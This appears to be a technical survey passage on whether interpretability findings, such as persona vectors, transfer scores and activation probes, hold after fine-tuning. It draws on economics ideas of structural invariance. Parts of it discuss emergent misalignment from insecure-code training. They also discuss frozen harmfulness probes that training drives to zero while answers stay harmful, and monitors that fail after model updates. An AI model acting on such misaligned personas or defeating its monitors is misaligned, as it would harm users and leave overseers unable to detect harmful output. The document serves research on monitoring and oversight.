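The most demanding test of whether a finding holds across regimes is to use it to predict what further training will do. Language models have no equivalent of the ridge regression formula, but several groups have tried to predict particular changes from the original model's activations. Developers can also use a finding to shape the training itself, but this may change the relation they were relying on.

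### Persona vectors

Fine-tuning on narrow data sometimes changes a model's behaviour broadly. For example, a model trained to write code with security holes may start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model already had a direction in its activations that represents a character trait, and the training strengthens it.

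In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a way of finding such directions, which they called persona vectors. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the procedure. Researchers prompt a model to answer questions in character, for example as an evil assistant, and then in the opposite character. Another model discards the answers that don't fit. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of answers:

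$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}.$$

To forecast the effect of a dataset, Runjin Chen and colleagues compare its answers $y$ with the answers $y'$ that the original model gives to the same prompts $x$:

$$\text{projection difference} = \text{average of } \big(h(x,y) - h(x,y')\big)\cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

If the training answers lie further along the "evil" vector than the model's own answers do, fine-tuning is expected to make the model more evil. In experiments, the size of this gap predicted how far traits shifted after fine-tuning.

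Persona vectors remain usable after a lot of further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) extracted them from checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors from the first 0.22% of pre-training could still steer the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pre-training was only about 0.3. Steering towards evil or sycophancy became less effective after DPO, so the direction was more stable than the strength of its effect.

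A direction can stay stable through fine-tuning and still not give a good forecast of what the training will do. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. After low-rank LoRA training, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and its activations had moved towards the misaligned persona. After full fine-tuning, 0.3% were misaligned, and the activations had moved away from the persona. A forecast based only on the data and the original model would have missed this difference, because both were the same in the two runs.

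The form of the training data also affects whether a model becomes misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified SAE features that could make four open models misaligned when amplified. They searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most. Training on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on model-written questions and answers with the same content did. This suggests that raw text should not be ranked by how strongly it activates a feature. The problem is smaller for persona vectors applied to chat answers.

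Projection also measures only the traits someone has thought to include. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied eight persona vectors to two kinds of training text that implant the same seven false facts. Only the sycophancy vector separated the two kinds for all seven. The method could not have flagged a problem outside the eight traits.

Two related results are better described as early detection than as forecasts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before evaluations showed any misalignment, but measuring this requires the fine-tuned model. Drake and Eberstadt measured how much moving along the persona direction changes the training loss. This measurement perfectly ranked four datasets by how much misalignment they caused, but they took it after full fine-tuning, and a random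 ranking would be perfect one time in 24.

### Simulating the effect of a dataset

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to forecast how fine-tuning will change a model without first choosing a trait direction. They run the training examples through the original model and average the activations at each example's last token. They then add a multiple of this average to the original model's activations while it answers test questions, and treat its answers as a forecast of how the fine-tuned model will answer.

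Their main test used data that makes a model favour something the text never mentions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place:

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

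The first two forecasts are close. The third has the right direction but badly underestimates the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also reduced the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so something other than the hidden bias caused that drop.

Wang and colleagues compare their method with a keyword search and with GPT-4o's reading of the data, both of which forecast 0% for every target. A more useful baseline is to assume that training changes nothing, which gives an average error of 46 percentage points over the four targets, compared with 41 for their method. They also tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the actual outcome, someone who didn't yet know the outcome couldn't have chosen the strength that way.

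### Which subjects will fine-tuning affect?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, forecast how much training on maths problems will change a model's scores in other subjects. Their method relies on the similarity between fine-tuning on examples and putting the examples in the prompt:

1. Run maths questions through the original model with and without two worked solutions from the training data in the prompt.
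2. Select the 100 SAE features that change most. Call this set $D$.
3. For another subject, such as law, measure how much the features in $D$ change when five worked examples from that subject are in the prompt.

If $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $q$ a question and $e$ the worked examples from the subject, the score is

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_q \sum_{j \in D}\big(z_j(e,q) - z_j(q)\big)^2.$$

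A higher score predicts a larger change in performance. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57 of the 100 selected features were among the 100 that changed most during actual fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on 817 maths problems and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects. The correlation between the score and the size of the change was between 0.77 and 0.81. A simpler version, which measures only how active the selected features are, ranged from 0.60 to 0.90. For Qwen, they also tested other predictors:

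| Predictor | Needs the fine-tuned model? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations on the subject | No | 0.03 |
| SAE activations, without first selecting features | No | 0.08 |
| Similarity between the subject and the training data | No | 0.11 |
| Similarity between the model before and after fine-tuning | Yes | 0.61 |
| Transfer score | No | 0.79 |

These are good baselines, and the result held up when Qwen was trained on code (0.77) or health conversations (0.71). But the main correlations are inflated because they include only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes. If the values were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.6 over all 14 subjects would rise to about 0.70 among the four most and four least affected, and to about 0.78 among the two most and two least affected.

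The comparison also lacks a simple baseline that guesses from subject matter. In Llama and Qwen, the subjects that changed most were engineering, physics and chemistry, and someone who knew only that the training data was maths might have predicted that.

The score predicts the size of a change in performance but not its direction. That mattered little here because performance fell in nearly every subject. Zhang and colleagues used the score to decide how much engineering and law data to add to the maths training. The resulting model did well in engineering and law while keeping most of its gain in maths.

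For RL, the score correlated only weakly with changes in performance. The worked examples were a poor guide to which features RL would change. The correlation became strong when Zhang and colleagues used the features that had actually changed, but finding those features requires the RL run. The link between features and subjects therefore seems to carry over to RL better than the method for predicting which features will change.

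### Which probes will fail after an update?

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan also tried to predict which frozen probes would lose accuracy, using only information available before testing them on the updated model. This information included the type of update, the probe's task and layer, its original accuracy, and geometric measures such as the distance between the two classes' average activations.

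Duan compared four standard learning methods with eight lookup tables. A lookup table simply predicts the average change seen in similar cases, such as the same layer and task. Each test left one group out of the training data, and the table below gives the average rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC:

| Left out | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
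| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One monitoring task | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

Duan had decided in advance that the predictor would succeed if it beat the best table by at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and it did so in three. The predictor would be useful for deciding which probes to retest first. When there was only time to retest 30% of them, choosing them by its ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did.

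The largest advantage, in the last row, is probably overstated. LoRA and merged LoRA count as separate families but damage almost exactly the same probes, so when one is left out, the training data still contains a near copy of it. The learned predictor can match the two by the purpose of the training, whereas a lookup table has no entry for an unseen family.

Internal measurements also contributed less than the overall result suggests, because most of the forecast's accuracy came from the type of training and the probe's task. In a separate comparison, a predictor that used only the type of update, the model, the task and the layer reached a correlation of 0.669. Adding the probe's original performance and the geometric measures raised it to 0.703.

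### Adding a persona vector during training

Persona vectors can also limit what a model learns. In preventative steering, the developer adds the unwanted trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. It may seem odd to prevent evil behaviour by adding an evil vector, but a simple example shows why it can work. Suppose the training data call for a trait level of $d$, the model's own level is $a$ and steering adds $s$. If training minimises

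$$(d-a-s)^2,$$

it ends at $a = d-s$. With $d=3$ and no steering, the model learns a level of 3. With $s=3$, the steering already supplies the trait, so the model's own level stays at 0.

Grant and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil answers. Its average "evil" score was 91.9 out of 100 without steering and 37.5 with it. Steering with a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. They also confirmed that the evil vector reverses the training signal along its own direction, as expected from the example. But cancelling that part of the signal weakened the protection but did not remove it, so the example leaves out part of the mechanism.

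The protection also weakened a harmless habit, writing in capital letters. When the evil answers were also in capitals, 99.4% of the unprotected model's text was in capitals, compared with 50.8% of the protected model's. Stronger steering removed almost all of the evil behaviour but also blocked the harmless habit.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) reports a better trade-off when teaching a model 1,000 new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93% but made the model hallucinate more. With preventative steering, hallucination stayed at its original level and accuracy reached 79%. Steering the model away from hallucination after ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy to 37%.

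In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) suppressed the trait less than Chen and Arditi had. They trained three models on answers full of hallucinations while adding the hallucination vector, and the trait scores were still between 70% and 95% at the strongest setting. Some of the difference may be because they steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer. The training data may also explain some of it.

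The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on a behaviour it wasn't meant to change. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72% to 4%. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the success rate on that benchmark from 8.2% to 11.9%, but compliance with unsafe requests fell on another benchmark. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores and the target trait would have missed these effects. Each result comes from a single training run.

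Drake and Eberstadt did the opposite, subtracting the persona vector while training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, while subtracting random vectors gave rates of 16% to 19%. The increase is expected from the simple example, where a negative $s$ makes the model learn a level above $d$.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes that removing a persona direction is not a general remedy. However, subtracting a vector differs from projecting it out, which deletes whatever the activations contain along that direction. Projection reduced misalignment in the paper's own experiments on the same medical data. The reversal is therefore a reason to avoid subtraction during training, but it is not evidence against projection.

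### Why locating a fact doesn't show where to edit it

An older way to act on a finding was to locate a fact in the model and edit the weights there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where causal tests located a fact was a poor guide to the best layer to edit. Researchers had often treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right place, but Hase and colleagues objected that an edit can succeed even if the location wasn't necessary or another would have worked better.

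Finding which layer produces an answer doesn't tell us which layers can be edited to change it. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the score for "Paris" when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in". Patching will correctly identify layer 5 as the source. But an edit that makes layer 12 add 6 to the score for "Rome" also changes the answer, because both layers write to the same residual stream. *Navigating by Old Maps* found a similar result for fine-tuning, where training the located circuit did little better than training random components.

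*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined edits that build steering into a model's weights. The edits survived later fine-tuning even in runs where the behaviour reverted, so checking that an edit is still there can't replace testing the model again.

### When using a prediction changes the outcome

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study cases like this, in which acting on a prediction changes what it predicts. If a model has parameters $t$, they write $D(t)$ for the distribution of data that results from using it. The error that matters is then

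$$PR(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(t)}\, \ell(z;t),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an example $z$. Accuracy on data from before the model was in use may no longer hold afterwards.

One of their examples is a biased coin. A feature $x$ is either 1 or −1, the model's forecast for the probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + tx$, and the true probability is

$$\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon t x,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the forecast's influence. Take $\mu = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $x = 1$. Before anyone uses a forecast, heads comes up 70% of the time, so the best fit is $t=0.2$. Once people act on this model, the probability rises to 72%, and the forecast of 70% is too low. Refitting gives $t=0.22$, which raises the probability to 72.2%, and further refitting settles at $t = \mu/(1-\varepsilon) \approx 0.222$.

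Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because the model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Another model may still have lower error on the data that its use would produce. In this example, error is lowest at $t = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.25$, because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more predictable. They prove that repeated refitting reaches a stable point if the loss is suitably curved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Without these conditions, refitting may never converge.

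This is close to the Lucas critique, with $D(t)$ in the role of $\theta(\lambda)$. Lucas considered any change of policy, whereas here the change comes from acting on the prediction itself. Goodhart's law covers cases where people optimise for the measure directly. All three apply when a developer trains a model to score well on a probe, because the developer fitted the probe to activations from before this training, and the training produces new ones. The guarantee about refitting doesn't carry over, though, because it assumes that the same $t$ always produces the same data, but a language model's activations also depend on all its earlier training.

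### Training against a probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this case directly, using probes for harmful output as the training signal for two models that readily complied with harmful requests. The probes stayed frozen in some runs and were updated throughout training in others. A separate model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1.

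When the probes were frozen, training drove their penalty to zero, but the judge's score stayed above 0.40. The probes no longer flagged answers that were still harmful, which the paper calls an instance of Goodhart's law. New probes could still separate harmful from harmless text, so the activations retained the information needed to distinguish them.

Updated probes remained informative, and training against them made the answers much less harmful with little loss of general ability. Probes trained from scratch on the resulting models had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. In a similar experiment on dishonesty, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes still had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99.

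The training made harmful answers rarer without teaching the models to refuse clearly. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts in the selected models. The models often treated the request as a harmless one, and a large share of responses were disrupted text. The honesty training did not have this problem.

Some people who work on AI safety argue that developers should never train on interpretability signals, because doing so could make the tools useless for oversight. The researchers present their results as evidence against a blanket ban, and the results do show that training on a probe does not always destroy the information it reads. But the new probes classified a fixed set of labelled texts from the same source as their training data, which is weaker evidence that a monitor would catch the harmful answers the trained model still gives.

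## What would count as a structural explanation

To call an explanation structural, a researcher has to name a class of changes and give evidence that the stated relations hold under all of them. It isn't enough that a circuit survives one fine-tuning run, since it may have survived only because the run was short. Economists and philosophers of science have defined this requirement in several ways, and a claim such as "these heads copy the hinted answer" falls short of each definition in a different way.

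### Autonomy

The economist Trygve Haavelmo gave a well-known example in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Someone testing a car on a flat, dry road can measure how its top speed depends on the pressure on the gas pedal. The relation may be very accurate, and good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But it doesn't show how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics, however, hold for each part whatever happens to the others. Haavelmo called relations like these laws highly autonomous, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch.

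To define the degree of autonomy, let $\Omega$ be all the structures that the economy might plausibly have, and $\omega_A$ the ones in which relation $A$ holds. The larger $\omega_A$ is relative to $\Omega$, the more autonomous the relation. Suppose a developer lists 20 possible fine-tuning runs, and the heads would still copy the hinted answer after 16 of them. If every run has equal weight, the claim that the heads copy the hinted answer has an autonomy of 0.8. That figure depends on which runs the developer lists and how they are weighted. Haavelmo offered no general rule for either choice, and called the construction of autonomous relations an art.

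Autonomy also differs from persistence, which depends on the changes that actually occur. The claim has an autonomy of 0.8, but it will seldom persist if developers mostly carry out the four runs that break it.

The claim about the heads combines two relations. Let $h$ be 1 if the prompt contains a hint and 0 otherwise, let $c$ be how strongly the heads write the suggested letter into the residual stream, and let $m$ be the resulting rise in that letter's score. Then

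$$c = a\,h, \qquad m = b\,c, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad m = ab\,h.$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 5$, a hint raises the score by 4. If further training changes the earlier layers so that the heads attend less to the hint, $a$ might fall to 0.2 and the rise in the score to 1. The combined relation then fails, but $m = 5c$ still holds, so a researcher who knew both relations only has to remeasure $a$. DPO did roughly this to GPT-2's toxic neurons, reducing their input but leaving the vectors they add almost unchanged. Haavelmo called combined relations confluent. They are never more autonomous than the relations they come from, and are usually less so.

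Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's potential influence (how much a change in it would alter the outcome) from its factual influence (how much it did alter the outcome in a given dataset). Economists tend to drop a factor that hardly varied in their data, and then can't explain why the simplified relation later stops holding. Circuit extraction carries the same risk, because it removes connections that have little effect on the test prompts. The original circuit for the Mary and John task lacked a path that mattered once Mary's name appeared twice.

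### Structural for which changes?

According to Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, Leonid Hurwicz's 1962 paper gave the clearest statement of the original meaning of "structural". In Hurwicz's sense, a relation is structural if it is invariant to a class of policy interventions, and economists can then use it to forecast the effects of policies in that class. So the claim about the heads can only be called structural with respect to particular changes. It could be structural for quantization and for further training on code, but not for training that penalises hint-following.

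Heckman adds that economists now use "structural" mainly for models with explicit equations and parameters, whether or not anyone has shown that the parameters are invariant. Interpretability researchers could easily make the same mistake. A circuit diagram looks structural because it describes the inside of a model in detail, but a detailed description of one checkpoint may have very little autonomy.

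A researcher doesn't always need to know the whole structure. Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that many policy questions require only certain combinations of the structural parameters, and that economists can often estimate these combinations without knowing each parameter. Heckman calls this Marschak's Maxim. In the example above, a developer who wants to know how much a hint will affect the answer after an update needs only the product $ab$. If the planned training doesn't change $ab$, the developer doesn't need to know whether $a$ and $b$ have each stayed the same.

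### Why successful patching isn't enough

The philosopher James Woodward developed a related criterion for sciences with few exceptionless laws. In Woodward (2000), *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, a generalisation can explain an outcome if it is invariant, meaning that it still holds under at least some interventions on the variables it mentions. An intervention on $X$ to test its effect on $Y$ must change $X$, affect $Y$ only through $X$, and be uncorrelated with $Y$'s other causes.

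In Woodward's example, a barometer's reading predicts storms because air pressure affects both. If someone repeatedly nails the dial to a position chosen by a random number generator, the readings no longer predict storms, so the barometer doesn't explain the storms. The gas law passes this kind of test because heating a gas at constant volume raises its pressure by the predicted amount.

Woodward separates changes in the variables a relation connects from changes in background conditions. The range of changes under which a relation holds is its domain of invariance. Patching the heads intervenes on $c$ and shows that changing $c$ changes $m$ while the weights, which are background conditions for this relation, stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a patching experiment in the original checkpoint doesn't test whether the relation still holds afterwards.

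If $b$ changed sign, as happened with GPT-2's name-copying heads, the heads would promote the hinted answer in one checkpoint and suppress it in the other, but patching would show a strong causal effect in both.

The original finding was still an explanation by Woodward's standard. A relation doesn't have to survive every change to explain something within its domain, and the heads did cause the original model to follow hints. A structural explanation must also have a domain that includes the planned training.

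Fine-tuning is also a poor intervention on the heads, because it changes many other parts of the model. If a model follows fewer hints after training on code, a change in the heads may not be the cause. Researchers need to fine-tune the model to test invariance, then patch the heads in the new checkpoint to find out what they do now.

### Testing whether a relation's parameters stay fixed

Econometricians have turned invariance into a statistical test. Suppose an equation predicts $y$ from an input $z$. Super exogeneity, the property that Ericsson and Irons tested in British data, has two parts. The equation must be a sound basis for estimating the parameters of interest, and those parameters must not change when the process that generates $z$ does. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, write the second part as

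$$\frac{\partial \phi_1}{\partial \phi_2} = 0 \quad \text{for all } \phi_2 \in C,$$

where $\phi_1$ are the parameters of the equation for $y$, $\phi_2$ are those of the process behind $z$, and $C$ is a class of interventions. They include $C$ because no real process is invariant to every possible change.

Their test works like this:

1. Model $z$ on its own and look for dates at which it shifted unexpectedly. The method tries a separate indicator variable for every date, in batches, and keeps the significant ones.
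2. Add those indicators to the equation that predicts $y$ from $z$.
3. Check whether they improve the prediction. If the relation is invariant, $z$ already accounts for the effect of the shifts, so the indicators should add nothing.

For the heads, $z$ is $c$ and $y$ is $m$. The researcher knows when training took place, so there is no need to search for the date. Let $N$ be 0 for measurements from the original checkpoint and 1 for those from the new one, and fit

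$$m = b\,c + \gamma N + \delta\,(N \times c).$$

If $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are both close to zero, the relation between $c$ and $m$ has stayed the same. For example, if the relation is invariant with $b = 5$, $m$ should fall to 1 when $c$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If $m$ instead falls to 0.4 and $\gamma$ is zero, $b$ has dropped to 2 and the claim has failed for this kind of training.

The test can easily miss a failure. Hendry and Santos simulated two linked variables for 100 periods and changed every parameter of the system for the last 25, while keeping the variables' long-run averages the same. A standard test at the 1% level detected the change in less than 13% of runs. When they instead made a small, one-period change to the two intercepts, the test detected it almost every time, because the long-run averages had moved. They therefore designed their own test to look for shifts in averages.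 Lindé also found that super exogeneity tests miss the Lucas critique in small samples.

Interpretability researchers can avoid part of this problem by patching $c$ to several different values and measuring $b$ directly in each checkpoint. If they only observed $c$ and $m$ on ordinary prompts, they would have little chance of noticing a change in $b$ after a training run that hardly changed $c$. Patching also keeps other heads that respond to the hint from distorting the estimate. Researchers still have to choose training that could plausibly change $b$, because almost any claim would look invariant across a long list of harmless updates.

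### What causal abstraction adds

A claim about an algorithm is harder to test across checkpoints than a claim about named heads, because the algorithm may move to other parts of the network. Causal abstraction addresses this by matching the network to a simpler causal model. For the hint, the causal model might have two variables, the suggested letter $L$ and the answer, and a rule that the answer equals $L$. The researcher matches $L$ to some part of the network's activations, then changes both the network and the causal model in corresponding ways.

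For example, the researcher takes the part matched to $L$ from a run with the hint C and inserts it into a run with the hint B. In the simple model, $L$ changes from B to C, so the answer does too. The network should do the same. If $\tau$ translates the network's state into the simple model's variables, the general requirement is

$$\tau(\text{network after intervention } I) = \text{simple model after the matching intervention } I^*.$$

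This gives "the same algorithm" a precise meaning. After fine-tuning, a researcher can keep $\tau$ fixed to test whether the algorithm is still in the same place, or keep the simple model and search for a new $\tau$ to test whether the algorithm survives anywhere in the network. These tests correspond to frozen and refitted probes. If $\tau$ is very flexible, the search may find a match even when the network doesn't implement the algorithm, so it needs a control, such as the same search in an untrained network.

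A match found in one checkpoint applies only to that checkpoint and to the inputs and interventions the researcher tried. Other explanations may match too, as Méloux and colleagues showed with a small XOR network.

The same limits apply to a stricter standard in Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. They define explanatory faithfulness for a given model and data distribution, so an explanation could meet this standard perfectly and fail after the model's next update.

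Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a single ideal explanation to recover, whereas Williams and colleagues reject the search for one true decomposition. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention, and they cite causal abstraction as a formal way to relate descriptions at different levels. Their standard is more useful for the question of invariance because, if several explanations fit the original checkpoint equally well, researchers can prefer the one that makes better predictions about the fine-tuned versions.

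### What might stay the same

The studies of training suggest four candidates, and each has evidence against it:

| Candidate | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Trained models kept seven or eight of the top eight heads for following a document. | Heads in the Pythia models took over one another's jobs during ordinary pre-training. |
| Feature directions | Olmo-3's direction for evaluation prompts hardly moved after SFT. | A direction from a base model caused backtracking only in the fine-tuned model. |
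| Algorithms | The procedure for the Mary and John task persisted in Pythia while its heads changed. | Five epochs of training on wrong answers reversed GPT-2's name-copying heads. |
| The rule by which data and objective produce mechanisms | Projections onto persona vectors predicted how far traits would shift. | The same insecure code had different effects with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. |

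More abstract descriptions usually survive more changes but predict less. For example, "The model uses its context to choose an answer" would survive almost any fine-tuning but would hardly help anyone decide which heads to disable. Woodward's criterion helps exclude such claims because it requires an explanation to state how changing its variables would change the outcome.

Heads, directions and algorithms are supposed to stay the same during training, while the rule in the last row should predict how they change. For the hint-following heads, the rule would give $a$ and $b$ for any mix of training data, just as the ridge regression formula gives the weights for any correlation. Until such a rule exists for language models, the most useful candidate is probably an algorithm whose strength researchers remeasure after each update, at least when training doesn't penalize the algorithm's answers.

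### Comparing models trained from different seeds

What it means for two models to have the same mechanism depends on which of its properties someone compares. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes of correspondence. They apply to the hint-following heads as follows:

| Axis | Question about two models |
|---|---|
| Functional | Do both have heads that copy the hinted answer? |
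| Developmental | Did these heads appear at a similar point in training? |
| Positional | Are they in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth? |
| Relational | Do they receive input from, and send output to, the same kinds of component? |
| Configurational | Do they occupy similar regions of weight space or activation space? |

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on 1-back heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. For a text of $n$ tokens, in which head $k$ gives the attention $A_k(i,j)$ from token $i$ to token $j$, the score is

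$$R_k = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_k(i, i-1).$$

A score of 1 would mean that the head always attends only to the previous token. Trott calculated these scores on ten short stories for four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds per model and 16 checkpoints per seed.

The highest score in each model began to rise around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in these maximum scores across all seeds and sizes. The heads' positions varied much more than the timing, especially between models of different sizes. In larger models, the scores rose earlier and more steeply and reached higher peaks.

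The size effect may arise partly because Trott used the maximum score across heads, and a model with more heads has more chances to contain one with an extreme score. The later part of the rise is hard to date because Trott had at most one checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 50,000. The scores measure where heads attend, and Trott acknowledges that this is not enough to establish what the heads do.

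As a test of structure, the results are limited mainly because the seeds shared the same data and objective. They show that the timing is robust to a different random start, but not whether it is robust to a different regime. The mechanism is also an especially favourable case. Attending to the previous token is simple and helps predict almost any text, so training should favour it in every run.

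The positional axis may work better for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version than for comparing models trained from different seeds. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect head 3 to do the same job in two models trained from scratch. A fine-tuned model keeps the numbering of its original. Trott concludes that the field should aim to map a model's design to the mechanisms it develops, which is close to the rule by which data and objective produce mechanisms.

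### Could small changes predict a large one?

Economists can sometimes predict the effects of a new policy without a structural model. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, prove that in a broad family of models, economists only need to know how the economy responds to surprise departures from the existing policy rule, including both immediate departures and announcements of future ones.

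Suppose output falls by 2 for every percentage point added to this year's interest rate and by 1 for every point people expect to be added to next year's. An economist who doesn't know this has observed two surprise rate rises. A one-point rise for just this year lowered output by 2, and an announced one-point rise for both years lowered it by 3. A proposed rule would raise the rate by one point this year and half a point next year. That path is half of each surprise added together, so the economist can correctly predict that output will fall by $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2.5$ without knowing how people make decisions.

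The result requires two restrictions:

- The economy responds linearly, so a shock twice as large has twice the effect, and the effects of different shocks add up.
- Policy affects people's behaviour only through the current and expected path of the policy instrument, such as the interest rate. It doesn't matter whether that path comes from a new rule or from departures from the old one.

Under these restrictions, the prediction is robust to the Lucas critique, because people expect the new path from the start. But Lucas's inflation example does not meet them, because a new policy changes both prices and what sellers can infer from them. McKay and Wolf also say that their method is poorly suited to changes in the inflation target, which alter the economy's long-run state.

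An exact prediction for any path of $T$ periods requires $T$ different kinds of shock. McKay and Wolf had two, one with a fairly brief effect on interest rates and one with a more gradual effect. For each new rule, they used the combination of the two that came closest to it. This worked well for several rules in their application but not for a fixed interest rate.

Researchers could apply the same approach to a network by briefly fine-tuning many copies of it on different datasets, measuring how each run changes $a$ and $b$, and combining the results to predict a new run. This works almost exactly for one small step of plain gradient descent. The gradient on a mixture of two datasets is the weighted average of their separate gradients, so the change in the mechanism is approximately the weighted average of the separate changes. Researchers can also create as many of these "shocks" as their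 compute allows, while economists have to find them in historical data. Networks don't anticipate future training, so nothing in this approach corresponds to announcements.

The most obvious weak point is the assumption of linearity. In the ridge example, the weight on input two falls from 0.282 to 0.238 when the correlation between the inputs drops from 0.9 to 0.8. Extending that change in a straight line to a correlation of zero predicts a weight of −0.11, but the true weight is 0. The small change was measured exactly, so the error comes from the straight-line extrapolation.

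The small runs may also miss some of the changes that the large run makes to the model's weights. A language model's weights can move in billions of directions, and ten short runs explore only ten. Researchers could check for this beforehand by measuring how much of the gradient on the new data they can reproduce by combining the gradients on the old datasets. A large remainder would be a reason not to trust the forecast.

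The equivalent of the second restriction would be that training affects the mechanism only through quantities measured in the small runs. That isn't true if the order of the data, the learning rate or the training method matters, as it did for the insecure code.

*Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (Wang, 2026) describes a related problem with policies built from a series of surprises. People may treat a few moderate surprises as temporary, but large, persistent surprises in the same direction may lead them to conclude that the regime has changed and revise their beliefs. Many small updates in the same direction can likewise take a network's weights to a point where the responses measured at the start no longer apply, even though the network has no beliefs about its training regime to revise.

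### Is it cheaper to explain each version again?

Someone who monitors a model could repeat the analysis after every update instead of searching for invariance. The evidence on probes supports this, since refitting recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy in Duan's tests, and the person refitting can often reuse the old labelled prompts. Testing for invariance requires researchers to fine-tune and analyse many models, most of which nobody will use.

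A rough calculation shows how strong the objection can be. Suppose a new analysis takes 1 unit of work, a quick check of the old explanation takes 0.2, and establishing invariance takes 30. Invariance then saves 0.8 units per update, so establishing it reduces the total work only after 38 updates, even if the old explanation passes every check. Developers will replace many models before updating them that many times.

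The objection is therefore convincing for routine monitoring of one model. It's weaker when a developer has to choose between training plans, because a new analysis is possible only after training. The developer can try both plans if they are short LoRA runs, but a long RL run may be too expensive to repeat, and the model may behave badly during training. Repeated analysis also can't show by itself whether a mechanism has changed, since two extractions from the same checkpoint can give different circuits.

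Marschak's Maxim suggests a compromise. Researchers can look for invariance only in the quantity that a decision depends on, and reanalyse anything else when they need it.

### A test protocol

A test for the hint-following heads could go as follows:

1. **Name the changes covered.** The claim might cover SFT and LoRA runs on up to 10,000 examples without hints, all starting from the same checkpoint. It might explicitly exclude training that penalises hint-following.
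2. **State the prediction beforehand.** For example, patching the same eight heads will reverse at least half of the switched answers in every fine-tuned model, and their effect will keep the same sign. The researchers should record the prediction and its cut-offs somewhere with an external timestamp.
3. **Check that the test can fail.** They should repeat the measurements on the unchanged model to see how much the results vary, then deliberately alter the heads in one copy and confirm that the test detects it.
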